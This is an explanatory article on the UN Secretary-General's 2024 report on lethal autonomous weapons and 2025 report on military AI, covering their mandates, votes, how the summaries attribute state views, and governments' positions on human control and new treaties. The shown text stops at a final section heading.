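# The UN Secretary-General's reports on autonomous weapons and military AI

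## How the reports are commissioned, compiled and read

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, sent the General Assembly two reports on autonomous weapons and military artificial intelligence (AI). *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (A/79/88, 2024) deals with weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. States have never agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and some drop the word "lethal". *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (A/80/78, 2025) concentrates on the other military uses of AI, from logistics and intelligence to software that supports commanders' decisions.

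Both reports consist mostly of text written by others. Replies from governments and organisations fill 160 of the 2024 report's 179 pages. A summary of the governments' replies takes up about a dozen more, and Guterres's own conclusions take up less than two. Someone who quotes "the Secretary-General's report" may therefore be quoting Guterres, a paraphrase of an unnamed government, or a campaign group.

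### Why the question moved to New York

States had already discussed autonomous weapons for a decade in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to discuss LAWS, and the group produced 11 guiding principles in 2019. Both the parties and the group decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024) reports that the group agreed on very little at a session in August 2024, where many delegations wanted legally binding limits but India, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed language they found too restrictive.

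All 193 UN members belong to the General Assembly, whereas a state outside the CCW can only observe in Geneva. Draft resolutions on disarmament are voted on first in the First Committee, where every member has a seat, and then in the full Assembly, the plenary. They pass by majority, and no state has a veto. These resolutions create no legal duties for states, but the Assembly can use them to give the Secretary-General a task.

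In October 2023 Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Austria then submitted a draft resolution with 42 co-sponsors to the First Committee. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), more than 100 countries by then regarded a new treaty as necessary, urgent and achievable. In their replies in the 2024 United Nations report, states gave two reasons for going to the Assembly. Several regretted the slow pace in Geneva, and several valued the Assembly's wider membership.

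The objections were mostly about the forum. In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the record of the committee's vote, Russia argued that the draft would undermine the GGE, and that the group already included the key states working on these weapons and balanced humanitarian concerns against defence interests. Iran abstained, partly because the draft did not define its subject. The United States voted in favour but rejected any "parallel process" and said the time was not right to negotiate a treaty. A yes vote could thus mean support for a treaty or only for collecting opinions, so the large majority is weak evidence of support for a treaty.

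### From resolution to report

Austria's draft became resolution 78/241, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), a year later. Before then, states had discussed military AI in several groupings outside the UN, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which ran both consultations. The votes below on the first resolution come from the United Nations' *First Committee list of draft proposals for the 78th session* (2023). For the second resolution, the committee vote comes from a United Nations press summary and the plenary vote from the UN General Assembly record.

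| | Report on LAWS (A/79/88) | Report on military AI (A/80/78) |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Resolution 78/241, paragraphs 2 and 3 | Resolution 79/239, paragraphs 7 and 8 |
| First Committee: for, against, abstaining | 164, 5, 8 | 165, 2, 6 |
| Plenary: for, against, abstaining | 152, 4, 11 (22 December 2023) | 159, 2, 5 (24 December 2024) |
| Request sent to states | 1 February 2024 | 12 February 2025 |
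| Cut-off for replies | 25 May 2024 | 11 April 2025 |
| Date on the report | 1 July 2024 | 5 June 2025 |
| Replies from single states in the annex | 43 | 31 |

People often mix up the committee and plenary figures. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, for example, uses the committee count. Support was lower in the plenary mostly because fewer states voted there, 167 compared with 177 in the committee. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against in the plenary, according to CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In the committee vote on military AI, only North Korea and Russia voted against.

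States also voted on individual paragraphs of the first resolution. No state voted against paragraph 2, which requested the report, in either round. Even Russia only abstained. Paragraph 3, which invited organisations other than states to send their views, drew three votes against each time.

Paragraph 2 required the Secretary-General to ask member and observer states for their views on LAWS, covering humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns and the role of humans in the use of force. The Assembly then wanted "a substantive report reflecting the full range of views received", with the views themselves in an annex. Paragraph 3 extended the invitation to international and regional organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry, whose replies were to go into the annex in their original language.

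The Assembly repeated this pattern for military AI, with three changes. It asked about opportunities as well as challenges, told the Secretary-General to focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems, and requested a catalogue of "existing and emerging normative proposals", meaning proposed rules and standards.

The Assembly asked for one report on LAWS, for its 79th session, and one on military AI, for its 80th. Neither resolution set up a recurring series, so any further report needs a new mandate.

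The steps after adoption were the same both times:

1. UNODA sent every member and observer state a note verbale (a formal diplomatic note) that drew attention to the request, and wrote to the other invited bodies.
2. It collected replies until the cut-off. Later ones go on its website and stay out of the report.
3. The Secretariat condensed the states' replies into a summary without attribution, sections II to VI of each report.
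4. Guterres added his own observations and conclusions as section VII.
5. The replies follow in two annexes, the first for states and the European Union, the second for everyone else.

Fewer states answered the second request than the first, perhaps partly because they had 58 days to do so instead of 114.

### The drafting code

In the 2024 report, paragraphs 4 to 87 summarise what states wrote, and paragraphs 88 to 93 give Guterres's own views, often in the first person. "Several States" call for a treaty in paragraph 69, and Guterres makes his own call for one in paragraph 90. The resolution required him to reflect the full range of views, but not to agree with them or take a middle position.

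Sentences in the summary begin with "States noted", "Many States", "Several States" or "Some States", or with the impersonal "It was noted" and "The view was expressed". The drafters do not define these terms, give numbers for them or name any government, though the natural reading is a descending scale from general agreement to one state's view. Because the summary has to cover the full range of views, a position that one state holds can get its own sentence next to a position that dozens hold.

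The summary's words for quantity are not a dependable guide to numbers either. According to the summary, "many" states considered the GGE the appropriate forum, while "several" called for negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 27 submissions that considered the CCW the preferable or appropriate forum and 35 that clearly supported negotiating such an instrument (*Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2024). The comparison is rough, because the tally includes some late replies and the coalition, which campaigns for a treaty, has an interest in the result. Still, a reader who takes "several" to mean fewer than "many" could easily misjudge which position on this central question had more support.

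A reader can trace an unattributed view by looking for its wording in the annex. Paragraph 50, for example, opens with "The view was expressed" and lists possible military benefits of autonomous weapons, among them avoiding errors that stem from an operator's "moral, religious and ethical predisposition". This is an odd source of error to list, since many other states want to preserve human moral judgment. The Russian reply, on page 96, makes the same argument in the same order: operators' mistakes, then their "mental or physical state", then their "moral, religious or ethical beliefs". The small differences in wording fit a translation from Russian. Russia had already told the First Committee in November 2023 that such weapons reduce "the risks associated with the human factor".

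The Russian reply matches only part of the paragraph. The same list includes lower risk to defence personnel and more efficient use of labour, but neither is in the Russian reply, so they must have come from at least one other government. The phrase "the view was expressed" therefore does not reliably indicate a single author, and here it covers a combination of views that perhaps no single state would endorse in full.

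In paragraph 40 of the summary, "the view was expressed" that states should not use LAWS to seek "absolute military superiority and hegemony". The same phrase appears in China's reply, on page 36, which opposes using the systems for that purpose. Because the summary does not name China, the sentence looks like a general principle of restraint, when it is also a remark by one major military power about its rivals.

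The summary leaves out replies from the Red Cross, campaigners, researchers and companies. It includes the Red Cross's working definition of an autonomous weapon only because some states drew on it in their replies. Guterres gives outside views slightly more space in section VII, where he refers to states, international organisations and civil society together when describing the strength of interest in the subject. He gives no numbers there either, using phrases such as "widespread recognition".

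### Who replied, and who is missing

Published counts of the replies submitted for the 2024 report disagree. Klare and Liang, writing for the Arms Control Association, count replies from 73 states and 33 civil society organisations. Stop Killer Robots counts 91 replies. Of these, 58 came from states, groups of states or international organisations, including 49 from single states. Annex I of the report contains 43 replies from single states, two joint texts and one reply from the European Union.

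Two joint texts explain most of the gap. One is a communiqué from a summit of 22 Ibero-American countries, and the other comes from 14 states behind a draft CCW protocol. Many of the signatories also replied individually. The annex names 59 different UN members, plus the State of Palestine, an observer. The European Union replied on behalf of 27 governments, 14 of which appear nowhere else in the annex. The figure of 73 very probably comes from adding these 14 to the 59.

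Stop Killer Robots counted documents before the report came out. It counted 49 replies from single states, which included the 43 in the annex and six others from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Brazil, Chile, El Salvador, Peru, and Trinidad and Tobago. These six presumably missed the cut-off. It also counted some regional declarations as separate submissions, while the annex includes them in national replies. The West African declaration, for instance, is part of Sierra Leone's reply.

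The figure of 33 civil society groups is harder to reproduce. Annex II has 28 civil society entries, several of them from coalitions, and one from the Red Cross. The number may come from subtracting 58 from the campaign's total of 91, which includes late replies from bodies that are not civil society groups.

India and Russia voted against resolution 78/241 but still submitted replies, and Russia's begins by welcoming the resolution's adoption. Other governments with an obvious stake did not reply in 2024. Iran and Türkiye, which Human Rights Watch lists among the states investing heavily in military AI and autonomous weapons, are absent from that year's annex, as is Ukraine. Iran and Ukraine did reply in 2025.

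The United States is the most conspicuous absence from the annex of A/80/78, the 2025 report. It was one of the 22 original sponsors of the UN General Assembly draft that became resolution 79/239, and it had replied the year before. It may have replied after 11 April 2025, since UNODA places submissions received after that date in its online Documents Library. Eleven of the 22 sponsors sent no national reply in time. The European Union's submission covers five of them, which leaves Brazil, Canada, Kenya, the Philippines, Türkiye and the United States. Egypt is the only African state in the annex, so the report's summary is a poor guide to what African governments think about military AI.

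Industry hardly took part. The Assembly had invited both scientists and industry to contribute, but the 2024 annex has no entries from either. The 2025 annex has three from the scientific community and one from Microsoft.

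## What the 2024 report on autonomous weapons records and recommends

In their 2024 replies, governments broadly agreed that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons. They repeatedly cited three of its rules. Distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians. Governments disagreed about whether these rules are enough for weapons that select their own targets, and about where to negotiate any new ones.

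These seven replies, from the annexes of the 2024 United Nations report, cover most of the range.

| Reply | New binding rules | Human control | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Existing law already supplies the framework | Avoids the term "meaningful human control"; wants appropriate human judgment | GGE |
| Russia | No convincing grounds for any | Humans should have control, in forms each state chooses | GGE only |
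| China | Would consider a ban on "unacceptable" systems, once states agree on a definition | Military AI should always stay under human control | CCW |
| India | Leaves the nature of any instrument open | Compliance with the law requires control | CCW, with no parallel mandates |
| Austria | Treaty by 2026 | Meaningful human control over every permitted system | Names no single forum |
| Chile and 13 others | Treaty as soon as possible | Ban on systems without meaningful human control | Offers a draft CCW protocol |
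| Red Cross | New rules urgently, including a ban on targeting people | Control over the weapon's effects in each attack | Names no forum |

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Austria, Costa Rica, Luxembourg and Mexico want to drop the word "lethal". Austria pointed out that humanitarian law protects civilians against injury as well as death, and Costa Rica noted that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon. China and Israel want to keep the word. China argued that without it the talks would lose their humanitarian purpose and mix up two categories of weapon. Pakistan's reply suggests a compromise in which "lethal" stays but means that a weapon is capable of lethal force, so that the rules apply whether or not anybody dies.

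States also disagreed about whether such a weapon must contain AI. Mexico listed AI-based technology among the essential elements, while Singapore noted that engineers can build these weapons with ordinary rules-based programming. The Red Cross defines them by the role humans play in selecting and attacking targets, so that the definition still applies when the technology changes. This seems the safer choice, since a simple sensor-triggered weapon can raise the same legal questions as one that uses machine learning.

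Germany and the Philippines would exempt air defences. Germany calls the Patriot missile system "automatic" rather than autonomous, because its algorithms are deterministic (the same input always gives the same result) and do not rely on probabilities. The Philippines argues that interceptors only respond to an attack under way. The United States also cites Patriot, arguing that armed forces have for decades used weapons that select and engage targets "without legal controversy". Under the Red Cross's wording, a Patriot battery in automatic mode would apparently count as an autonomous weapon, though states could still permit it.

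Some governments define the category so narrowly that a ban would barely restrict them. Germany defines a LAWS as a system that acts outside human control and can set its own objectives. Russia's definition covers only "fully autonomous" uncrewed weapons "other than ammunition", which would seem to exclude drones that carry a built-in warhead and destroy themselves on impact. The United Kingdom wants no state to develop "fully autonomous" weapons, but it has none and does not intend to build any.

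The State of Palestine worried about a loophole in definitions that cover only weapons that work "without human intervention". A manufacturer could avoid such a definition by having an operator press a key before each strike without thinking about the consequences. Palestine would disregard such "nominal human input", as would the Netherlands and the Red Cross.

China, India and Russia want the GGE to give priority to definitions. Luxembourg, Mexico, the Philippines and Sri Lanka said that negotiations can start without a definition. The GGE works by consensus, so if a definition had to come first, a state that opposes new rules could delay them indefinitely by refusing to agree on one.

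### How much control humans must keep

"Many" states stressed human control over the use of force. Paragraph 13 of the summary contains their list of what people would need to retain:

- enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with the law
- the ability to exercise the judgment that humanitarian law requires
- the ability to limit the types of tasks and targets
- the ability to limit the duration, area and scale of use
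- the ability to change the system's objective or mission
- the ability to interrupt the system or switch it off.

A commander can meet the first four conditions before launch, but the last two usually require a link to the weapon afterwards, and an enemy may jam that link. Mexico wants constant monitoring and the ability to stop the system. Finland wrote that human involvement does not always require a constant connection if the user has ensured compliance in another way.

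Paragraph 12 also records the objection that a focus on "meaningful human control" is not useful and that no single standard would be appropriate. The United States took this position, arguing that machines should carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and that the right amount of human judgment varies with the situation. It also argued that a computer might perform some functions better than a person. South Korea added that human involvement is not necessarily required to comply with humanitarian law.

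Russia rejected "meaningful human control" as a term with no legal bearing, but called human control over these weapons an important limitation. Its version of that control is loose, since Russia said that either a human operator or an "upper-level control system" should be able to intervene, and did not say that a person must run that system.

Israel wrote that no rule of international law refers to human control over weapons. Sri Lanka, which wants a treaty, also wrote that existing humanitarian law does not specifically require such control, and saw this as a reason to write new rules. Mexico considers the requirement implicit in existing law. Disagreement over a treaty therefore does not always reflect disagreement over current law, and part of the dispute is about what the law should be.

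The Red Cross offered a way to avoid the contested phrase "human control". In its view, the law requires control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon at every stage. A treaty could achieve this by limiting the weapon's design and use.

### Claimed benefits and feared harms

Paragraph 50 lists the possible military benefits:

- safer and more efficient operations
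- greater precision, and with it better protection of civilians and better compliance with the law
- less risk to a state's own personnel
- fewer errors caused by an operator's condition or beliefs
- more efficient use of labour.

The United States argued that precise weapons that select their own targets advance a main purpose of humanitarian law, because they put civilians at less risk than weapons without such features. India, Israel and the United Kingdom also expect autonomy to help with compliance.

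Supporters of new rules also said autonomous weapons have benefits. New Zealand, which seeks binding prohibitions, referred to "legitimate military benefits", the phrase that opens the summary's list of benefits. Switzerland, a lead sponsor of resolution 78/241, mentioned improved safety and efficiency. The point about labour probably comes from Japan, but Japan was discussing weapons that keep a human involved, while the summary applies the point to autonomous weapons in general.

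None of the state replies in the annex gives casualty figures to support the claim about protecting civilians. The concerns are also mostly predictions. Pakistan warned that weapons acting at machine speed would leave less time to calm a crisis, and that governments might use force more readily if their own soldiers were not at risk. Costa Rica feared that drug traffickers would acquire autonomous weapons, and many states expected an arms race.

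Ireland, unusually, cited numbers from a review of 133 biased AI systems in civilian use, 44.2 per cent of which showed gender bias. The review covered only systems already known to be biased, so the figure does not measure how common bias is in civilian AI, let alone in weapons.

### Whether existing law is enough

Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States consider existing humanitarian law sufficient. The United Kingdom described it as flexible and independent of any technology, and said it has "no gap" on autonomy. Japan wants "effective rules" but not legally binding ones, and Canada could not see what gap a treaty would fill.

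States that want a treaty said it would further develop the law of armed conflict, clarify how existing rules apply, and fill gaps. Pakistan answered the claim that existing law is sufficient by arguing that if it were enough to state that humanitarian law applies to a weapon, states would never have needed the existing CCW protocols. Guatemala thought that a weapon outside human control would leave no one to hold criminally responsible. The United Kingdom answered this kind of worry by saying that accountability can never pass from people to a machine. Even under that principle, a prosecutor would have to show what an operator knew or intended.

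The two sides draw opposite conclusions from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The article obliges the protocol's parties to review whether a new weapon is lawful, but it does not set out a method or require them to publish the result. New Zealand regards these reviews as necessary but too weak to deal with autonomous weapons on their own. Russia concluded from the absence of such requirements that reviews are a national matter and that a universal mechanism would be futile.

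States also disagreed over the Martens clause, a treaty provision under which the "principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience" still apply where no specific rule exists. Sri Lanka thought that a weapon without meaningful human control would most likely violate both. Russia denied that these principles could be the sole ground for restricting a weapon.

China, Finland and Norway stand between the states that want new law and those that see no need for it. China wrote that there is "considerable uncertainty" about whether existing law is adequate, and suggested that states could ban unacceptable systems as they had banned blinding lasers. However, it wants agreement on definitions first and opposes blanket bans. Finland would accept either a political or a legal instrument. Norway was open about the form of an instrument but insisted that any prohibition be binding.

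### The two-tier approach

"Many" states supported the two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate the rest. According to the 2024 United Nations report, states suggested that a system belongs in the prohibited tier if it:

- is inherently indiscriminate
- cannot distinguish combatants from civilians
- is designed for use against civilians or civilian objects
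- cannot determine whether damage to civilian objects would be excessive
- causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering
- has effects that people cannot reliably predict, understand or explain
- has effects that people cannot limit and control.

For the remaining weapons, states proposed limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the number of attacks. They also proposed legal reviews, testing, training and mechanisms that make a weapon destroy or deactivate itself.

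Suppose an army builds a small drone to destroy self-propelled artillery. After a soldier launches it, the drone flies a search pattern, compares its camera images with stored shapes of such guns, and dives on the first match without anyone approving the strike.

Suppose also that the drone reliably tells guns from tractors in trials, its users understand how it behaves, and its warhead is small. It then passes most of the first-tier tests. The fourth is the difficult one, because the drone cannot weigh damage to a farmhouse against the military value of a gun. The drone passes if the commander can make that judgment before launch, but if the machine itself must make it, the drone belongs in the prohibited tier, as would nearly every other autonomous weapon.

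The second tier would then set the conditions of use. The army might have to limit the drone to attacking guns, flying for 20 minutes and operating within a few square kilometres without villages, and fit it with a self-destruct mechanism. Launching it over a crowded town would break those conditions, even though the weapon would still be a permitted type. Israel drew this distinction when it objected to judging such weapons by their capabilities without considering their operational context.

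One proposal in paragraph 81, to require human approval of "any decision to use force", does not fit this scheme well. A drone that needed such approval would no longer be autonomous under most of the definitions in the replies, so the rule would in effect ban all autonomous weapons.

If the army changed the software so that the drone could extend its search area or add new kinds of target by itself, Finland and Norway would prohibit the drone because it could alter its mission without human approval. The Netherlands also suggested banning this type.

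In another version, the army programs the drone to target the outline of a person carrying a rifle. Several states, including Fiji, Kiribati, Malawi and Palestine, would ban any system designed to target people directly. The Red Cross also wants this ban, because a generalised target profile is unlikely to capture the many signs that someone is surrendering, wounded or sick. It also considers killing people by machine process an affront to human dignity. Austria would ban such targeting where it violates human dignity, the principles of humanity or the public conscience, while Norway wrote only that it raises important questions. The United States did not propose this ban, and its reply suggests that it would judge the drone by the ordinary rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

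The two-tier approach has wide support, but its supporters disagree about how much the first tier should prohibit. The United States says its draft articles follow the approach, but it means the existing distinction between weapons that are unlawful by nature and weapons that combatants may use lawfully. Austria would add new prohibitions. Egypt used the same term for a ban on fully autonomous weapons combined with regulation of other military AI.

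### Geneva or New York

Some states that preferred Geneva also supported a treaty. France, Germany, Italy, Pakistan and the Philippines wanted a new CCW protocol. Chile and its 13 partners sent an eight-article draft that would ban systems that people cannot use with meaningful human control. Supporters of the CCW valued its military and legal expertise and the participation of the states with the most advanced weapons. Sweden blamed the slow progress on some states' lack of political will and doubted that another forum would change that.

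The United States and Israel warned that outside initiatives could lead to fragmentation, and Russia said a transfer to any other platform, "including the United Nations", would be counterproductive. Consensus suits these governments because it lets each of them block a text, but Japan argued for it on practical grounds, saying that rules work better if the states with advanced technology have agreed to them.

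Fiji, by contrast, wanted to "step outside" the GGE for a forum that could move faster, and Malawi asked the Assembly to consider starting negotiations in 2024. New Zealand, which values both venues, noted that the CCW's 126 parties are concentrated in the global North. Egypt attributed the GGE's minimal progress to states that believe they can keep a permanent advantage in these weapons.

### What Guterres concluded

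Guterres repeated the call for a binding instrument by 2026 that he had made in his policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace* and jointly with the Red Cross. The instrument would prohibit LAWS that no human controls or oversees "and that cannot be used in compliance with" humanitarian law, and regulate all other types. The quoted "and" leaves unclear whether a weapon would be banned for meeting either condition or only for meeting both, which would make the ban much narrower.

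The Secretary-General's moral language goes further than this formula. He wrote that international law should ban machines with "the power and discretion to take human lives", and that their autonomous targeting of humans "is a moral line that must not be crossed". But he did not list a ban on targeting people among the treaty's contents.

The remaining recommendations are more procedural:

- CCW parties should fulfil the GGE's mandate as soon as possible, and other states should attend as observers and consider joining the convention.
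- The Assembly should continue to consider the subject and keep itself informed of the work in Geneva.
- States could hold informal consultations on the matters raised in the report, and use the Summit of the Future in September 2024 to build momentum.
- States should ratify the Geneva Conventions, their Additional Protocols and the core human rights treaties, and apply existing law fully.

Guterres did not say which forum should negotiate the treaty. The GGE's mandate was to formulate "elements" of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report to the CCW's Review Conference in 2026. Waiting for that report would have left very little time to negotiate and conclude a treaty that year.

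### Was recognition "widespread"?

Guterres wrote of "widespread recognition" that LAWS could have harmful effects. This is fair, since even the sceptics acknowledged risks. Russia, for instance, wanted to keep the weapons from non-state groups that might use them illegally.

He also saw "widespread concern" that the weapons may strain or erode existing legal frameworks. Of the 43 states that replied individually, only Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States plainly considered existing law sufficient, so "widespread" is numerically defensible. But it obscures the fact that three of those four are permanent members of the Security Council.

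His claim of "widespread recognition" that human control is essential for compliance with the law is harder to defend. Many states hold this view, but Israel, South Korea and the United States directly disputed it. "Recognition" also implies that these states had overlooked an established fact, when they had rejected a contested legal argument.

The report came out on 6 August 2024, three weeks before a GGE session. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) urged governments to heed the call for a treaty and to negotiate it in a new forum, though Guterres had not recommended a new forum. Stop Killer Robots quoted his sentence about the moral line and welcomed the attention to concerns that the Geneva talks had not reflected. The report's annex includes replies from both organisations, so their approval was to be expected. At that month's GGE session, Stop Killer Robots (2024) told delegates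 that political will was growing and that they must heed the call for new law by 2026.

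## What the 2025 report on military AI records and what followed

The second report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), is mostly about systems that sort intelligence, suggest targets, guard computer networks or plan deliveries, but do not fire weapons. People act on the results, so the problem of human control differs from that of autonomous weapons, which can strike without anyone approving the target. An officer who uses advisory software still gives the order, but may not have enough time or information to overrule the software. Much of the report concerns this possibility.

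### What armed forces use AI for

Some governments described systems they already have. France uses an acoustic analysis system called Oreille d'or ("golden ear") to sift large volumes of sound data, so operators can concentrate on the signals that matter. South Korea is running a "smart camp" pilot project for its peacekeepers in South Sudan. Japan's defence ministry chose seven priority fields for AI in 2024, ranging from target detection to office work.

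The most sensitive systems in the report are decision-support systems. According to the Red Cross, they combine sources such as satellite images, sensor readings, social media posts and phone signals to give commanders analyses, recommendations or predictions. Such a system might mark a building as a probable headquarters, and an officer would then have to judge whether attacking it would be lawful.

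States named these opportunities in paragraphs 7 to 14 of the summary:

- faster analysis of intelligence, and a more accurate picture of where civilians are
- detection of cyber intrusions and AI-generated disinformation
- cheaper logistics, maintenance and training
- less danger to personnel, for example in disposing of unexploded ordnance
- better monitoring of ceasefires and arms control agreements
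- evidence for investigations into civilian casualties.

Austria explained that software can help arms control by picking out tanks, missiles and troop movements in large collections of satellite images, which makes violations harder to hide. However, the summary mostly describes what AI "could" do and gives no measurements of what it has done for civilians or for peace.

### How the risks arise

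The summary lists speed first among both the advantages and the concerns. Military planners speak of an "observe, orient, decide, act loop", in which a force sees a situation, interprets it, chooses a response and carries it out. AI shortens this cycle, and an opponent that fears being too slow has a reason to shorten its own. Pakistan warned that war at "machine speed" would give diplomats less opportunity to intervene in a crisis. The United Kingdom, which generally favours military AI, also expects it to compress decision times dramatically and "tax the limits of human understanding".

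Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it, gets worse when people have less time. The summary attributes the bias to "insufficiently trained human operators", which implies that training would cure it. But the Red Cross finds that the bias is especially strong under pressure, and soldiers in combat are usually under pressure.

The system's recommendations may also become unreliable during a war, if the enemy changes its tactics and the training data no longer match the battlefield. A commander who then attacks solely on the system's recommendation is, in the Red Cross's phrase, a "human rubber stamp". Pakistan added that commanders might later blame the AI, which would complicate war crimes investigations.

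Governments described several routes to unintended escalation. The Netherlands worried that a system's analysis might misrepresent what a military intends, and that new AI applications may appear faster than defences against them, which would favour attackers. Pakistan worried that better surveillance could give a state a "false sense of confidence" that it can destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike, and that an attacker could start a conflict by feeding corrupted data to an early warning system. South Korea and Austria, by contrast, expected better information to help leaders avoid miscalculation. Both effects are plausible, and which one prevails probably depends on whether leaders have time to check the system's output.

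AI capabilities can also spread more easily than most military hardware. Microsoft wrote that actors with few resources can now obtain capabilities that once required large investments, and that open-source models in particular increase the risk of misuse. Austria feared that large language models would give expertise to people who want to make weapons, from 3D-printed gun parts to modified pathogens. If a weapons programme needs fewer specialists and less space, inspectors are less likely to find it. Germany warned that someone could combine protein-modelling software such as AlphaFold with synthetic biology to design harmful proteins that escape detection.

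Export controls are one response to this risk, but Egypt opposes "discriminatory" ones and Indonesia does not want rules that limit developing countries' access to AI. Ukraine pointed out that no multilateral framework controls the spread of weapons with integrated AI.

Several states were concerned about AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and order the use of nuclear weapons. Japan recalled that in 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Pakistan urged every nuclear-weapon state to endorse the principle of human control. China, India and Russia did not mention nuclear weapons in their replies.

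Much of this technology comes from civilian companies. Norway warned that armed forces that depend on commercial suppliers may lose control over updates to their own systems. Microsoft supports human oversight and international norms, with compliance mechanisms "where appropriate". It also asks governments to avoid "overly prescriptive" requirements, which would affect its own business, and to support voluntary industry codes.

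### Binding rules, voluntary norms or neither

These replies from the annexes of the 2025 United Nations report show how far apart the positions are.

| Reply | New rules | Human role and "responsible use" | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Clear guidelines and national laws; does not mention a treaty | "People-centred" AI, with weapons under human control | A UN role and inclusive platforms |
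| India | "Appropriate" regulation of uses, but not of the technology | Human judgment and oversight; accepts "responsible use" | Names none |
| Iran | Legally binding arrangements | Wants "peaceful" in place of "responsible" | UN, by consensus |
| Netherlands | Flexible governance that leaves room to innovate | Judgment and control that suit the context | Inclusive global dialogue |
| Pakistan | Guidelines, plus negotiated measures on nuclear risks | Human control over nuclear decisions | Several existing UN bodies |
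| South Korea | Too early for binding ones | Appropriate human involvement | UN talks alongside outside initiatives |
| Russia | Neither restrictions nor norms of "responsible" use | Control in forms each state chooses | GGE and Disarmament Commission |
| Red Cross | Existing law first, with additions where necessary | Humans must make the legal judgments | Names none |

El Salvador wants binding instruments eventually, but would begin with agreed standards of responsible behaviour because the technology is moving faster than the law. South Korea argued that states first need a shared understanding of what responsible military AI is.

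The word "responsible" is itself in dispute. It comes largely from outside the UN, from the summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023, and from a political declaration led by the United States. Paragraph 46 records that "several States" opposed norms of responsible use because the concept lacked consensus. Iran and Russia both hold this view and could agree to delete the word, but they are unlikely to agree on a replacement because their reasons are nearly opposite. Iran finds the word too abstract for the treaty it would like. Russia sees no grounds for new rules and regards the concept as a Western one with no basis in international law.

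Russia's description of the summits as a project of "a group of Western States" is only partly accurate, because Kenya, Singapore and South Korea were among the hosts in 2024. China does not share the objection to the word "responsible" and called for a "prudent and responsible" approach in its own reply.

The Assembly had affirmed in resolution 79/239 that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. Iran also disagreed with this, saying it was "premature to assert the full applicability" of international law, including humanitarian and human rights law. This objection differs sharply from the other states' views, but it appears in the annex and not in the summary, so someone who reads only the summary would think no state disputed the point.

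On "meaningful human control", the replies partly repeat the 2024 debate about weapons. Norway and Peru insist on it, and Russia again says that the term has no legal bearing. Indonesia supports the idea but wants states to agree on what "meaningful" requires in practice. The Netherlands says that more human control does not ensure more responsible AI, and would set the degree of control case by case. Decision support illustrates the Dutch point, since an officer required to confirm every recommendation could do so without checking any of them.

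### Where to hold the talks

Russia considers the GGE the best forum for military AI in general and says the group's discussions already go beyond LAWS. Egypt replied that the group is not universal and has no mandate for such a broad subject. Egypt has the stronger case on the mandate, which is limited to LAWS.

Supporters of UN talks disagreed about what form the talks should take. Egypt wanted a single new platform. Singapore was "favourably disposed" to an open-ended working group, which every UN member can join and which usually meets over several years. France favoured a dedicated process, perhaps in the First Committee, with rules adopted by consensus. Russia opposed any additional forum.

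Pakistan proposed dividing work on military AI among existing bodies. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, would address the nuclear risks, and the UN Disarmament Commission would write guidelines. The First Committee would review regular reports from the Secretary-General. Pakistan values the Conference's consensus rule because it protects every state's vital interests, but the rule also gives every state a veto, as it does in the GGE.

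### What Guterres concluded

Guterres said the main challenge was maintaining human responsibility and accountability. He accepted that military AI might protect civilians by making operations more accurate, but said that its reported uses in current conflicts, which he did not name, raised concerns about human control and about fighting in densely populated areas.

In paragraph 58 of the 2025 report, the Secretary-General describes machines with the power and discretion to take human lives as "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". He does not add, as he did in 2024, that international law should ban them, probably because the report focuses on uses other than LAWS. He had not changed his mind, since he repeated his call for a treaty in a video message to states in May 2025, less than a month before the date on the report.

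His other requests to governments were:

- Nuclear-armed states should agree that humans, and not machines, will make any decision on nuclear use.
- States should meet their obligations on chemical and biological weapons and assess how AI affects the treaties.
- They should examine how civilian AI finds its way into military use.
- They should consider confidence-building measures in their own regions, such as exchanges of information about policies and practices.
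- They should help all countries to take a meaningful part in UN talks, for example through training.

Guterres's request on nuclear weapons is narrower than the promise France, the United Kingdom and the United States made in 2022, which also covers actions that inform a decision. Under his wording, a president could order a launch based on a warning that only software had assessed, because a human would still have made the decision.

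The main recommendation, in paragraph 66, is that states take "concrete steps" during the Assembly session that began in September 2025 towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" to deal comprehensively with military AI. Guterres did not say whether the process should produce a treaty, norms or only discussion, or choose a forum for it. Given the replies, almost any choice would have put him in open disagreement with a large group of governments.

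### Resolution 80/58

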